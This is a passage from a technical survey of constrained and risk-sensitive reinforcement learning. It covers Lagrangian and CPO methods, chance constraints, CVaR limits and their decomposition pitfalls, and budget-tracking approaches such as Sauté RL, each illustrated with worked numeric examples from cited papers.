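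An example from McMahan and Zhu shows how remembering past costs can help an agent stay within a budget. The budget is 25. Each run first incurs a cost of 25 with probability 1/2, and the agent then decides whether to take a rewarding action that costs another 25. The best policy without memory takes the action half the time, so its mean cost is 12.5 + 12.5 = 25, but a quarter of the runs cost 50. An agent that remembered the first cost could take the action only when that cost was zero, and no run would exceed 25. The expected-cost constraint gives no reason to prefer this policy, because its mean cost and mean reward are the same.

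### Adjusting the price of cost

Linear programming needs a manageable list of states and known transition probabilities, and a walking robot has neither. The usual alternative is the Lagrangian method, which penalizes each unit of cost by an adjustable amount λ, called the multiplier. Training repeats three steps.

1. Run the current policy several times and average the total costs.
2. Add η × (average cost − d) to λ, where η is a small step size. If the result is negative, set λ to zero.
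3. Change the policy to increase the expected value of reward − λ × cost.

The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above the limit d and falls while it is below. With d = 25 and η = 0.01, an average cost of 45 raises λ by 0.2, and an average cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1.

The method rests on rewriting the constrained problem as

maximum over policies of the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of [ expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d) ].

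If a policy's expected cost exceeds d, a larger λ lowers the bracket, so the minimum is minus infinity. If the cost is below d, the minimum is at λ = 0, where the bracket equals the reward. The policy with the highest minimum is therefore the one with the highest reward among those that satisfy the constraint.

Step 3 is ordinary reinforcement learning with an altered reward, so the method works with almost any existing algorithm. Sootla and colleagues credit Ray and others with creating the first Lagrangian versions of PPO, SAC and TRPO, three widely used algorithms, in 2019. These Lagrangian versions are still standard baselines. Tetteh and Fleming point out that updates to λ depend only on the mean cost, so two policies with the same mean cost produce the same update even if their costs are distributed differently.

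λ and the policy can oscillate because each adjusts to the other. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, for a fixed policy, the exact best λ jumps from zero to its largest permitted value as the mean cost passes the budget. Changing λ in small steps avoids that jump but can still lead to oscillation. This happens with the five options from the first section if the budget drops from 25 to 4. When λ is above 4/9, the agent prefers option C, whose mean cost of 1 is under budget, so λ falls. When λ drops below 4/9, the agent switches to option E, whose mean cost of 10 is over budget, so λ rises again. In the long run the agent takes option E a third of the time, and its average cost is exactly 4. But if the engineers stop training and deploy the current policy, they get either option C, which leaves some of the budget unused,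 or option E, whose mean cost is two and a half times the budget.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty in a monitoring task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place. No fixed weighting of the three rewards reliably produces the right behaviour. The paper's solution is to let the agent observe λ and to keep updating λ after training ends. The long-run averages then provably meet the requirements with probability one. Any finite stretch of time can still fall short, so this is not a hard bound on a run.

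A common remedy for oscillation is PID control, which adjusts λ according to the current excess and its trend as well as the accumulated excess. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this remedy and calls the instability a broadly recognized problem. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses PID control to train a driving policy, but still limits the expected discounted cost.

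### Constrained policy optimization

Under the Lagrangian method, policies may exceed the mean-cost limit for much of training and satisfy it only at the end. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm designed to keep the mean cost close to the budget after every update. CPO searches a small region around the current policy, called the trust region, for the best policy whose estimated expected cost is at most d. It calculates the multiplier from scratch for each update, whereas the Lagrangian method carries λ over from the last one. If no policy in the region satisfies the limit, CPO uses that update only to reduce cost.

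The estimate comes from runs of the old policy, so the new one can still go over budget. Achiam and colleagues prove that its expected discounted cost is at most

d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²,

where δ is the size of the trust region, γ is the discount factor, and ε measures how much the new policy's choice of action can change expected cost in any one state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the permitted excess is 140. If no step can cost more than 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100 anyway, so in this case the theorem guarantees nothing.

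CPO did much better than that in the experiments. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone and to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the mean cost near the limit throughout, whereas the Lagrangian method often over- or undercorrected. In one task, a four-legged robot trained with the Lagrangian method roughly met the limit until it learned to run, at around update 350. Its cost then shot up faster than λ could adjust. Researchers continue to build on CPO, for example in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

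### Fixing the price in advance

With an expected-cost penalty, λ never changes during training. For the five options, the agent maximizes reward − λ × mean cost:

| λ | A | B | C | D | E | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 7.9 | 9 | 11 | E |
| 1 | 1 | −16 | 7 | 0 | 2 | C |
| 10 | 1 | −196 | −2 | −90 | −88 | A |

Option E beats option C when 12 − 10λ > 8 − λ, which means λ < 4/9. Option C beats option A when 8 − λ > 1, which means λ < 7. The agent therefore takes option E when λ is below 4/9, option C when it is between 4/9 and 7, and option A when it is above 7.

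No value of λ makes the agent choose option B, which is the best choice under the hard bound. Its cost is always 20, the highest mean cost of the five options, so its score falls fastest as λ rises. An engineer who raises λ from 0.1 to 1 to avoid a cost of 1,000 moves the agent from option E, which can cost at most 100, to option C, which can cost 1,000. Raising λ above 7 removes the danger but leaves a reward of only 1.

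A fixed penalty weight λ can also fail to select the best option when the constraint is on mean cost. Take three options with rewards of 1, 3 and 12 and mean costs of 0, 5 and 10. If the limit on mean cost is 5 and randomizing is not allowed, the second option is best. Its penalized score is 3 − 5λ, but the other two scores average 6.5 − 5λ, so at least one of them is higher for every λ. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue from this kind of failure that a fixed penalty is the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements.

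A suitable penalty coefficient can be hard to find even when one exists. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. With the same 20 values as step sizes, the Lagrangian method hit the target 15 times. It reached 84% accuracy when it did, compared with 74% for the penalty coefficient that came closest to the target. A finer search might have found a good coefficient, as they acknowledge, but each attempt requires a full training run. Achiam and colleagues had similar trouble with their four-legged robot. With a coefficient of 1 it incurred huge costs, and with a coefficient of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

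Ramirez and colleagues also object that a penalty makes it easy to weaken a requirement without anyone noticing. Lowering the coefficient on a language model's unsafe responses may look like tuning a setting, while raising a stated limit openly changes the policy. They accept that penalties suit soft preferences. If each unit of cost has a known price, as fuel does, a penalty at that price is exactly right and a budget would be arbitrary.

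### What a limit on the mean implies about large costs

A limit on the mean does restrict how often large costs can occur. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality holds for any t above zero:

probability that C ≥ t is at most (mean of C) / t.

The proof is that runs with a cost of at least t contribute at least t times their probability to the mean, and the other runs contribute at least zero.

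If the mean cost is 25, Markov's inequality implies that at most 25% of runs can cost 100 or more, and at most 2.5% can cost 1,000 or more. For the budget of 25, the bound is 25/25 = 100%, so it doesn't limit how many runs reach or exceed the budget. For the inequality to guarantee that at most one run in a thousand costs 1,000 or more, the mean would have to be at most 1.

The mean alone does not imply a tighter bound, because some distributions meet this one exactly. For example, a policy with a cost of 1,000 in 2.5% of runs and zero in the rest has a mean cost of 25.

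The bound is least adequate for the most severe outcomes. For a disaster that costs 1,000,000, a mean of 25 permits a probability of one in 40,000. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each make one trip a day makes 365,000 trips a year, so it could have about nine such disasters annually and still satisfy the constraint. If costs can be negative, the bound no longer holds, because runs with negative costs can offset high-cost runs without limit.

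### When the average is what matters

Expected-cost constraints work best when harms are small, add up, and recur over many independent runs. For example, tyre wear or a few seconds of delay matters little on any one trip, and the operator cares about the total.

Suppose an agent faces the five options 10,000 times, independently, and its overseer cares about total harm. Under the hard bound, the agent always takes option B, for a total cost of 200,000 and a reward of 40,000. Under the expected-cost constraint, it always takes option E, which halves the expected total cost to 100,000 and triples the reward to 120,000.

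The total under option E is also very predictable. If each of n independent runs costs between 0 and M, Hoeffding's inequality states that

probability that the average cost is at least t above its mean ≤ exp(−2nt²/M²).

For option E, M is 100, and matching option B's total would require an average 10 above the mean. The probability of this is at most exp(−200), which is effectively zero.

The next table applies the same inequality to a policy whose mean cost equals the budget of 25 and whose cost is at most 100 in every run.

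| Number of runs | Level that the average cost reaches with probability at most 1% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 40.2 |
| 1,000 | 29.8 |
| 10,000 | 26.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 25.2 |

A similar argument covers a single task that never ends. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a wireless transmitter that has to use as little power as possible while keeping the average delay within a limit. With high probability, the total violation under the paper's algorithm grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, even while the agent is still learning. Running it for 100 times as many steps therefore produces only about 10 times the total violation, or about a tenth as much per step. Steps below the limit offset steps above it in this total, which is reasonable for delays but not for injuries.

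The guarantee weakens quickly as the worst possible cost grows. To be 99% sure that the average cost is less than 5 above the expected cost, Hoeffding's inequality requires 922 runs if no run can cost more than 100. It requires about 92 billion if a run can cost 1,000,000, and few operators could continue through enough disasters for the average to approach the expected cost.

Whether the runs are independent matters just as much. If all 10,000 runs use the same software and a single fault would trigger option E's bad outcome in all of them, the expected total is still 100,000, but the total is 1,000,000 with probability 0.1. Adding more runs does not reduce that probability.

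## Limits on the tail: chance constraints and CVaR

A chance constraint controls how often runs go over budget, while a limit on the mean does so only weakly. People in finance express the same limit through value at risk (VaR), the smallest amount that C exceeds with probability at most δ. The chance constraint holds exactly when the VaR is at most d.

Under a chance constraint, it makes no difference how far a run exceeds its cost budget. Once the total passes a budget of 25, for example, further costs don't make the violation worse, so a robot that earns reward by speeding has no reason to slow down for the rest of the run.

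### How a small risk grows over many runs

The limit δ applies to a single run. If each run independently has a 1% chance of going over budget, the probability of at least one violation in 100 runs is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Over 500 runs, it is about 99.3%.

To keep the risk of any violation over 100 independent runs at 1%, an operator needs a δ of about 0.01% per run. This value also works if the runs depend on one another, because the probability of at least one violation is never more than the sum of the individual probabilities. But such a small δ is hard to check, because testers would need about 30,000 independent runs without a violation to be 95% confident that the true probability is below 0.01%.

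Training is hard for the same reason. The simplest method assigns a new cost of 1 to each run that goes over budget and 0 to every other run, then limits the mean of this new cost to δ. Any algorithm for expected-cost constraints can then train the agent, provided the agent observes its running total of the original cost. But if 1% of runs go over budget, a batch of 100 runs has a 37% chance of containing no violations, in which case the agent learns nothing from it about how to avoid them.

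### A stricter condition that is easier to estimate

Cantelli's inequality limits the probability of a large cost using only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of C. For any t above zero,

probability that C ≥ μ + t is at most σ² / (σ² + t²).

The proof applies Markov's inequality to (C − μ + u)², where u ≥ 0. This square is at least (t + u)² whenever C − μ ≥ t, and its mean is σ² + u², so the probability that C − μ ≥ t is at most (σ² + u²) / (t + u)². Choosing u = σ²/t minimizes this bound and gives the result.

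Now let t be d − μ, the gap between the mean and the budget. The bound is at most δ when σ² × (1 − δ) ≤ δ × (d − μ)². Taking square roots gives a sufficient condition for the chance constraint:

μ + σ × √((1 − δ)/δ) ≤ d.

For δ = 2%, the budget must be at least 7 standard deviations above the mean. If costs followed a normal distribution, about 2.05 would be enough. The condition is so strict because it has to work for every distribution with the same mean and standard deviation.

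The standard deviation also depends on the size of the violations. Options C and D from the first section satisfy a 5% chance constraint, but the left side of the Cantelli condition is 139 for C and 444 for D, far above the budget of 25. Option E also fails, at 141. The agent therefore takes option B, as it does under the hard bound. But the Cantelli condition can accept options that the hard bound rejects. A cost of 1,000 with probability 1 in 100,000 passes, because the left side is only 13.8.

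*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* builds this condition into an algorithm called Canary, which extends CPO. To estimate the variance, Canary needs the mean of C², but C² is not a sum of separate step costs. Canary therefore lets the agent observe the running total y and treats the growth in the squared total as the cost of each step. A step that costs c increases the squared total by c² + 2yc, so the same c adds more when y is already high. For example, if two steps cost 3 and 4, the squared total grows by 9 and then by 16 + 2 × 3 × 4 = 40, which adds up to 7² = 49.

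At each update, Canary first checks whether any policy in the trust region keeps the estimated mean within budget. If none does, it reduces the mean as far as it can. If the mean can be kept within budget but the Cantelli condition cannot be met, it moves as close to the condition as possible. Otherwise it maximizes reward subject to both.

The paper tests Canary with δ = 2% on three simulated tasks: a four-legged robot with a limited battery, a robot that navigates around hazards, and a small frozen lake with icy tiles. The table compares Canary with CPO using the 0-or-1 cost and with CVaR-CPO, a version of CPO that limits CVaR. Each method trained 30 agents per task, and the figures are averages over the second half of training.

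| Task and budget | Method | Runs over budget | Agents that met the 2% limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, 150 | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| Navigation, 100 | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| Frozen lake, 5.5 | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
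| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

Canary had the fewest violations on every task, but it earned the least reward of the three. On the navigation task, CVaR-CPO met the limit just as often and earned more. None of the Canary agents on the battery and navigation tasks satisfied the Cantelli condition. Most of them still met the 2% limit, because the condition is much stricter than the chance constraint. On the battery task, the budget was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean, short of the required 7. Cantelli's inequality then allows up to 2.6% of runs to go over budget, but only 0.2% did.

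### Turning a tail average into a minimization

CVaR, the average cost of the worst fraction α of runs, takes account of the size of violations directly. Calculating it from the definition means finding the worst runs first, and these change whenever the policy changes. The minimization formula from the first section, which Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced, avoids this problem:

CVaR = minimum over w of [ w + (1/α) × the mean of max(C − w, 0) ].

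Raising w by a small amount h adds h to the first term and lowers the second by h/α times the probability that C exceeds w. The sum therefore falls while C exceeds w in more than a fraction α of runs, and rises when it does so in fewer. The sum is smallest when w is the value of C at which the worst fraction α of runs begins. At that point, the second term is the average amount by which C exceeds w in those runs, so adding w gives their average C.

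In Oliveira's example, the loss is 0 with probability 0.80, 10 with probability 0.15 and 50 with probability 0.05. At α = 0.1, the expression in brackets is 40 for w = 0, 30 for w = 10 and 35 for w = 20. The minimum is 30, the same CVaR as before.

With this formula, an algorithm can search for the policy and w together. The CVaR is within budget exactly when, for some w,

mean of max(C − w, 0) ≤ α × (d − w).

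For a fixed w, this constraint limits the expected excess of cost over w. With d = 25, α = 0.1 and w = 15, the average excess over 15 must be at most 1. An algorithm can therefore use the Lagrangian method and adjust w as it trains, raising w when more than a fraction α of recent runs have costs above w and lowering it when fewer do.

A CVaR limit with α = δ implies the chance constraint, as shown in the first section, and also forces larger violations to be rarer. For any t above d, the runs that cost t or more all belong to the worst fraction α. If costs are never negative, these runs add at least t/α times their probability to the CVaR, so their probability is at most α × d/t. With α = 0.1 and d = 25, at most 0.25% of runs can cost 1,000 or more, whereas a limit of 25 on the mean cost would allow up to 2.5%. The Cantelli condition is stricter than the CVaR limit, because its left side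 is the highest CVaR at α = δ that any distribution with the same mean and standard deviation can have. Satisfying it therefore guarantees the CVaR limit.

### Why the best action depends on the past

Reinforcement learning usually relies on a Bellman recursion, like the one for drawdown limits. The recursion works for expected cost because the cost so far adds the same amount to the total whatever the agent does next. But it does not work for the CVaR of a whole run, because the cost so far helps determine whether the run will be among the worst.

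Suppose a run starts with a cost of 0 or 20, each with probability 1/2. The agent then chooses between a certain cost of 5 and a gamble that costs 0 or 8 with equal probability. With α = 0.5, the worst half of runs are the ones that start with 20, because the others cost at most 8. After a cost of 20, the gamble is better because its average total is 24, compared with 25 for the certain cost. After a cost of 0, the choice has no effect on the CVaR. Even an action that cost 15 would leave it unchanged, so the agent can take whichever action earns the most reward.

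An agent that recalculated CVaR at each step for the rest of the run would choose differently. The worst half of the gamble has a cost of 8, so this agent would always choose the certain cost of 5 and have a higher CVaR for the whole run. Researchers call this nested CVaR. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, note that it is convenient to calculate but hard to interpret, and that it often makes agents too cautious.

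Bäuerle and Ott solved the whole-run problem in 2011 by adding the running total to the state. For a fixed w, the agent minimizes the mean of max(C − w, 0). This depends only on the final total, C, so an ordinary recursion works. One then searches for the best w. However, the running total can take any value in a wide range, and the agent receives no signal until the run is over.

### Tracking the risk level

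Chow and colleagues proposed adding a different variable, the current risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1. They started from a formula by Pflug and Pichler that splits CVaR across the states s′ that may come next:

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For a fixed policy, it can be computed from the CVaRs of the possible next states, but each next state needs its own level. If p(s′) is the probability of moving to state s′, the CVaR of the loss after that move is CVaR(α) = max over ξ of Σ p(s′) ξ(s′) CVaR(s′, αξ(s′)), where the sum is over next states and CVaR(s′, αξ(s′)) is the CVaR from s′ at level αξ(s′). The weights ξ(s′) must lie between 0 and 1/α and average to 1 under p.

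Here p(s′) is the probability of moving to s′. The weights ξ(s′) lie between 0 and 1/α, and their mean is 1. The product p(s′) × ξ(s′) is the share of the worst runs that pass through s′, and α × ξ(s′) is the fraction of the runs through s′ that are among the worst. In the example above, all the worst runs start with a cost of 20, so ξ is 2 after that cost and the risk level rises from 0.5 to 1. At level 1, CVaR is the mean, which is why the gamble is better there.

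The formula is correct for a fixed policy. Chow and colleagues also used it to find the best policy, by choosing the best action separately for each state and risk level. Their algorithm calculates values on a grid of risk levels and interpolates between them. They concluded that it would find the best policy for every α at once. Many later papers adopted the method, including work on motion planning for automated vehicles.

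*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that this method can fail however fine the grid is. The counterexample uses rewards, so CVaR is the average of the lowest outcomes, and higher is better. A run starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, the agent can take a gamble that yields −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, or a safe action that yields 0. In the second state, it always receives 10.

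At α = 0.5, the safe action gives a CVaR of 0, since the worst half of runs are those that start in the first state. The gamble gives a CVaR of −14, since the worst half is then the 20% of runs that yield −50 and another 30% that yield 10. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

The table shows where the error comes from. It lists the formula's value for each action at different shares of the worst half assigned to the first state.

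| Share assigned to the first state | Gamble | Safe action | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

With rewards, the formula takes the lowest value over all possible shares. The correct method finds the lowest value for each action, −14 for the gamble and 0 for the safe action, and then picks the higher one. The decomposition picks the better action for each share and then takes the lowest result, which is 4. In effect, it lets the agent change its action in response to the assigned share, although the action determines which runs turn out worst. Choosing in the wrong order can raise the value but never lower it, so the method may overstate how safe a policy is.

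Hau and colleagues show that a similar decomposition does work for VaR. The VaR formula maximizes over the possible shares, so both choices are maximizations and their order does not matter. Their result does not affect Bäuerle and Ott's method, because that method tracks the running total.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to inconsistent risk levels. In a related example they study, the algorithm's policy takes the safe action in the first state when the risk level is at most 0.5 and gambles when it is higher. The recursion assigns that state a level of 0.5, so the agent takes the safe action. But then all the worst runs pass through that state, so its level should be 1, where the policy would gamble. No assignment of risk levels is consistent with both the policy and its worst runs.

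Godbout and Durand also prove that a single policy cannot always be optimal for every α, whatever algorithm is used to find it. In their example, the agent has three actions, and a different one is best for each of the starting risk levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. But in all three cases, the risk level is 0.5 when the agent has to choose, so a policy that depends only on the state and the risk level must act the same way in each. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level that matters.

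### A signal at every step

Muni and colleagues also used the running total, but fixed the delay in its signal. In terms of costs, their method gives each step a penalty equal to the amount by which it increases the excess over w. If w is 15 and three steps cost 10, 10 and 5, the running totals are 10, 20 and 25, and the penalties are 0, 5 and 5. The penalties add up to 10, the excess at the end of the run, so the best policy stays the same, but the agent now receives each penalty at the step that caused it.

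The change also makes the recursion converge from any bounded starting estimate. Bäuerle and Ott's recursion converges to the right answer only when started from a restricted set of unbounded functions. Its only bounded solution is zero everywhere, which gives the agent no information.

The new method can handle every α after a single round of training. It learns values for a grid of running totals, and each α has its own best starting point on the grid. Godbout and Durand's impossibility result does not apply, because agents with different values of α start with different thresholds and can therefore act differently later. The grid introduces an error in CVaR, and the bound on this error is proportional to the grid spacing divided by α. The same guarantee therefore requires a grid ten times as fine at α = 0.01 as at α = 0.1.

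Muni and colleagues tested the method on a small grid world where a robot must reach a goal while saving fuel and avoiding craters. Each step costs 1, a crater costs 10, and the robot sometimes slips in the wrong direction. As α fell, the robot switched to a longer route and entered fewer craters. The experiments used only tables of values, so they do not show how well the method works with neural networks.

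Optimizing CVaR also differs from limiting it. Chow and colleagues minimize the CVaR of cost, and Muni and colleagues maximize the CVaR of reward. An agent with a separate reward and a cost budget still needs something like a Lagrange multiplier to balance the two.

### Estimating the tail with neural networks

For robots with many possible states, researchers train a neural network called a critic to predict the remaining cost after each action. An ordinary critic predicts only the mean of this cost. To estimate CVaR, a critic has to predict more about the distribution of that cost.

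The first version of WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic) predicts the mean and variance of the cost and assumes its distribution is Gaussian. CVaR then has a simple formula, which at α = 0.1 is μ + 1.755σ. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) made the same assumption because its algorithm needs the CVaR for every data point in every update. The paper acknowledges that a Gaussian has a single peak and thin tails, but argues that this matters less when a collision limits the possible loss.

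A Gaussian critic can overestimate or underestimate CVaR. Option C costs 1,000 with probability 0.001, so its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 31.6. At α = 0.1, the Gaussian formula gives a CVaR of about 56, but the true value is 10. At α = 0.001, it gives about 107, but the true value is 1,000. The agents' costs in the Canary experiments also had far heavier tails than a Gaussian. On the battery task, a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation would underestimate the probability of going over budget by a factor of about two million.

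*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) avoids the Gaussian assumption by predicting quantiles, as CVaR-CPO does. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the cost that 10% of runs exceed. The critic learns it from a penalty of 0.9 for each unit by which its prediction is too low and 0.1 for each unit by which it is too high. The average penalty is smallest when 10% of costs are above the prediction. Averaging the highest predicted quantiles gives an estimate of CVaR.

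However, a critic that predicts a fixed set of quantiles can miss rare costs. Tetteh and Fleming used a critic with 32 quantiles in some of their experiments. If the quantiles are evenly spaced, the highest is at about 0.984. Options C and D have zero cost in at least 99% of runs, so even a perfectly trained critic would predict zero for all 32 quantiles. It would estimate a CVaR of zero for both options, although the true values at α = 0.1 are 10 and 100.

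Implicit quantile networks can predict any quantile, so they have no fixed gaps between quantiles. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) use one in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* and estimate CVaR by averaging random quantiles from the worst fraction α. They prove that the error in CVaR is at most the critic's root-mean-square quantile error divided by √α. If the quantile error is 5, the CVaR estimate can be off by up to about 16 at α = 0.1 and 50 at α = 0.01.

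Such errors can also weaken the penalty on cost. WCSAC adjusts its multiplier λ using the critic's own estimate of CVaR, so a critic that underestimates the tail early in training keeps λ too low. Keswani and colleagues instead adjust λ using the actual costs of recent runs. The critic still guides the choice of action, but violations in those runs raise λ even if the critic underestimates the tail. However, their main benchmark table reports mean costs, so it does not show whether the tail stayed within budget.

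Even an accurate critic has the same problem as nested CVaR. The critic estimates the worst fraction α of outcomes from the current state, and those may not be among the worst fraction α of whole runs. Muni and colleagues cite Lim and Malik's result that policies learned this way can be optimal for neither nested nor whole-run CVaR.

### Too few bad runs to learn from

All of these methods have to learn about the tail from the few runs that fall in it. With α = 0.02, a batch of 1,000 runs has only 20 in the tail. *BCPPO* (2026) notes that the noise in CVaR gradients estimated from such samples can grow in proportion to 1/α. The Canary paper finds the same pattern for the variance of CVaR estimates relative to their size.

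Canary's estimates avoid this problem when most runs have some cost, because every run then helps to estimate the mean and variance. They lose this advantage when costs are rare. With option C, a batch of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing no costs. Any method that relies on that batch alone would then estimate option C's cost as zero.

Formal guarantees require far more data. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) studies an agent that plans by simulating possible futures in a branching tree. The number of simulations its theorem requires at each branching point grows with 1/α². For costs between 0 and 1 per step, an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 148,000 simulations at α = 0.1 and 14.8 million at α = 0.01. The paper also proposes adding a safety margin to the estimated CVaR. This margin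 shrinks as the number of simulations grows, so the agent is more careful where it has less data.

Another approach is to replay high-cost steps more often. In some of Tetteh and Fleming's experiments, a quarter of each training batch came from the tenth of stored steps with the highest costs. This gives the critic more examples of high costs, but it also makes high costs look more common than they are unless the algorithm corrects for the sampling.

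Overestimating the tail can also stop an agent from exploring safe options. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested WCSAC in a maze with two routes to the goal. The short route has a small chance of a cost far above the budget, and the long route has a fixed cost within it. When the risk on the short route was low enough, the agent took neither and never reached the goal. They suggest that the critic overestimated the cost of the long route, so the agent never explored it or learned that it was safe.

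The paper's own method, ORAC, trains several critics and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. During exploration, it favours actions with high reward and low cost under its more optimistic estimates. ORAC found the long route. This optimism suits training in a simulator, where a wrong cost estimate does no real damage.

### What a CVaR limit still permits

An agent that estimated every CVaR perfectly would still choose option C under a budget of 25 at α = 0.1. Over 1,000 independent runs, the probability of at least one cost of 1,000 is 63%.

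The limit allows this because it restricts only the average cost of the worst tenth of runs. Among 100 runs, nine of the worst ten could have zero cost and the tenth a cost of 250, for an average of exactly 25. More generally, a policy that has a cost of M with probability p, and zero cost otherwise, satisfies the limit whenever p × M is at most α × d, which is 2.5 here. It may have a cost of 1,000 in one run out of 400, or 1,000,000 in one run out of 400,000. The fleet that makes 365,000 trips a year could therefore have a disaster with a cost of 1,000,000 about once a year, compared with about nine times a year if the same limit applied to the mean.

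A smaller α rules out option C. Its CVaR is 1/α for any α of at least 0.001, so it exceeds 25 once α is below 0.04, and the agent then takes option B. But if the probability of option C's bad outcome were 1 in 100,000, α would have to be below 0.0004 to exclude it. An engineer who wants a CVaR limit to rule out a particular disaster must therefore know roughly how likely that disaster is and have enough data to estimate a tail that small.

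## Budgets that may never be exceeded

Under a hard bound, the agent never takes option C, however unlikely its loss of 1,000 is, so the designer doesn't have to choose a tail fraction α. But the agent must track the loss accumulated in each run, because an action that is safe early in a run can exceed the budget if taken later.

### Why the agent must remember past costs

Castellano and colleagues show this with a task that has only two actions. Going left earns a reward of 1, causes one unit of damage and returns the agent to the same place. Going right ends the run. With a budget of 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every run earns a reward of 5 and causes exactly 5 units of damage.

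A policy without memory goes left with the same probability p each time. It goes left six times in a row with probability p^6, which is above zero unless p is zero. The only memoryless policy that satisfies the hard bound therefore goes right at once and earns nothing.

An expected-cost constraint allows a more useful memoryless policy. With a limit of 5, the agent goes left with probability 5/6, and both its damage and its reward average 5. But about 17% of runs have no damage, 33% have more than 5 units and 13% have more than 10. In this task, the hard bound removes all this variation without lowering the average reward.

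In a second version of the task, going left still earns 1 but causes damage only 60% of the time. The budget-tracking policy goes left until it has taken five units of damage, which earns at least 5 and about 8.3 on average. The policy that limits only expected damage earns the same on average, but its reward has a standard deviation of 8.8 instead of 2.4.

Memory also matters in less artificial tasks. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that can reach its goal by either of two paths through a hazardous area. Each path is within budget, but the paths cross, and a robot that switches paths at the crossing can exceed it. A robot that observes only its position cannot tell which path it took to the crossing.

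### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Castellano and colleagues prove that the agent can do as well as any safe policy if it knows its current state and how much of the budget is left, so it doesn't need to remember the whole run. Adding a memory variable such as the remaining budget to what the agent observes is called state augmentation.

Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues named after "safety augmented", uses the same variable with costs of any size. The remaining budget, z, starts at d and falls by the cost of each step. With a budget of 25 and three steps that cost 10 each, z goes from 25 to 15, 5 and −5. The agent receives its usual reward while z is at least zero. Once z is negative, it receives −n at every step instead, where n is a large number. Engineers track z and change the reward in the simulator, so they can train the agent with any standard algorithm.

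Sootla and colleagues prove three theorems about this method.

1. If nothing happens by chance, the problem with an infinite penalty has the same best policies as the problem with the hard bound.
2. With chance and a finite n, a Bellman equation holds, and the best policy needs to know only the state and z. As n grows, the best achievable value converges to its value under an infinite penalty. The proof assumes bounded rewards and transition probabilities that vary continuously with the state and action.
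3. If the problem with an infinite penalty has a best policy whose value is finite, that policy is also the best one under the hard bound.

The third theorem holds because an infinite penalty gives any policy with a chance of exceeding the budget an average reward of minus infinity. A policy with a finite average therefore never exceeds the budget. This argument fails for every finite penalty n, because n times a small enough probability is still small. The second theorem doesn't rule out overruns at finite n either, since it concerns the value of the best policy, not how often that policy exceeds the budget.

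### What a finite penalty allows

Training requires a finite n, so the agent may still risk going over budget if the reward is high enough. Suppose the agent chooses among the five options from the first section and receives −n instead of its reward if the cost exceeds 25. Option C then has an average score of 0.999 × 8 − 0.001 × n, and option B always scores 4. The agent takes option E if n is below 10, option D if n is between 10 and 212, option C if n is between 212 and 3,992, and option B if n is above 3,992.

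No fixed weight λ on expected cost made the agent choose option B. A large enough penalty n for exceeding the budget does, because B never exceeds it. But rarer violations require a larger n. If option C's bad outcome had a probability of one in a million, n would have to be about 4 million. In tasks where the agent can make a violation arbitrarily unlikely without ruling it out, there may be no finite n that works.

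The agent receives a penalty of n at every step after it goes over budget, so a violation near the end of a run leads to a much smaller total penalty than one near the start.

### Sauté RL in simulation

Sootla and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots. In most experiments, they trained each algorithm from five random seeds and ran each resulting policy 100 times.

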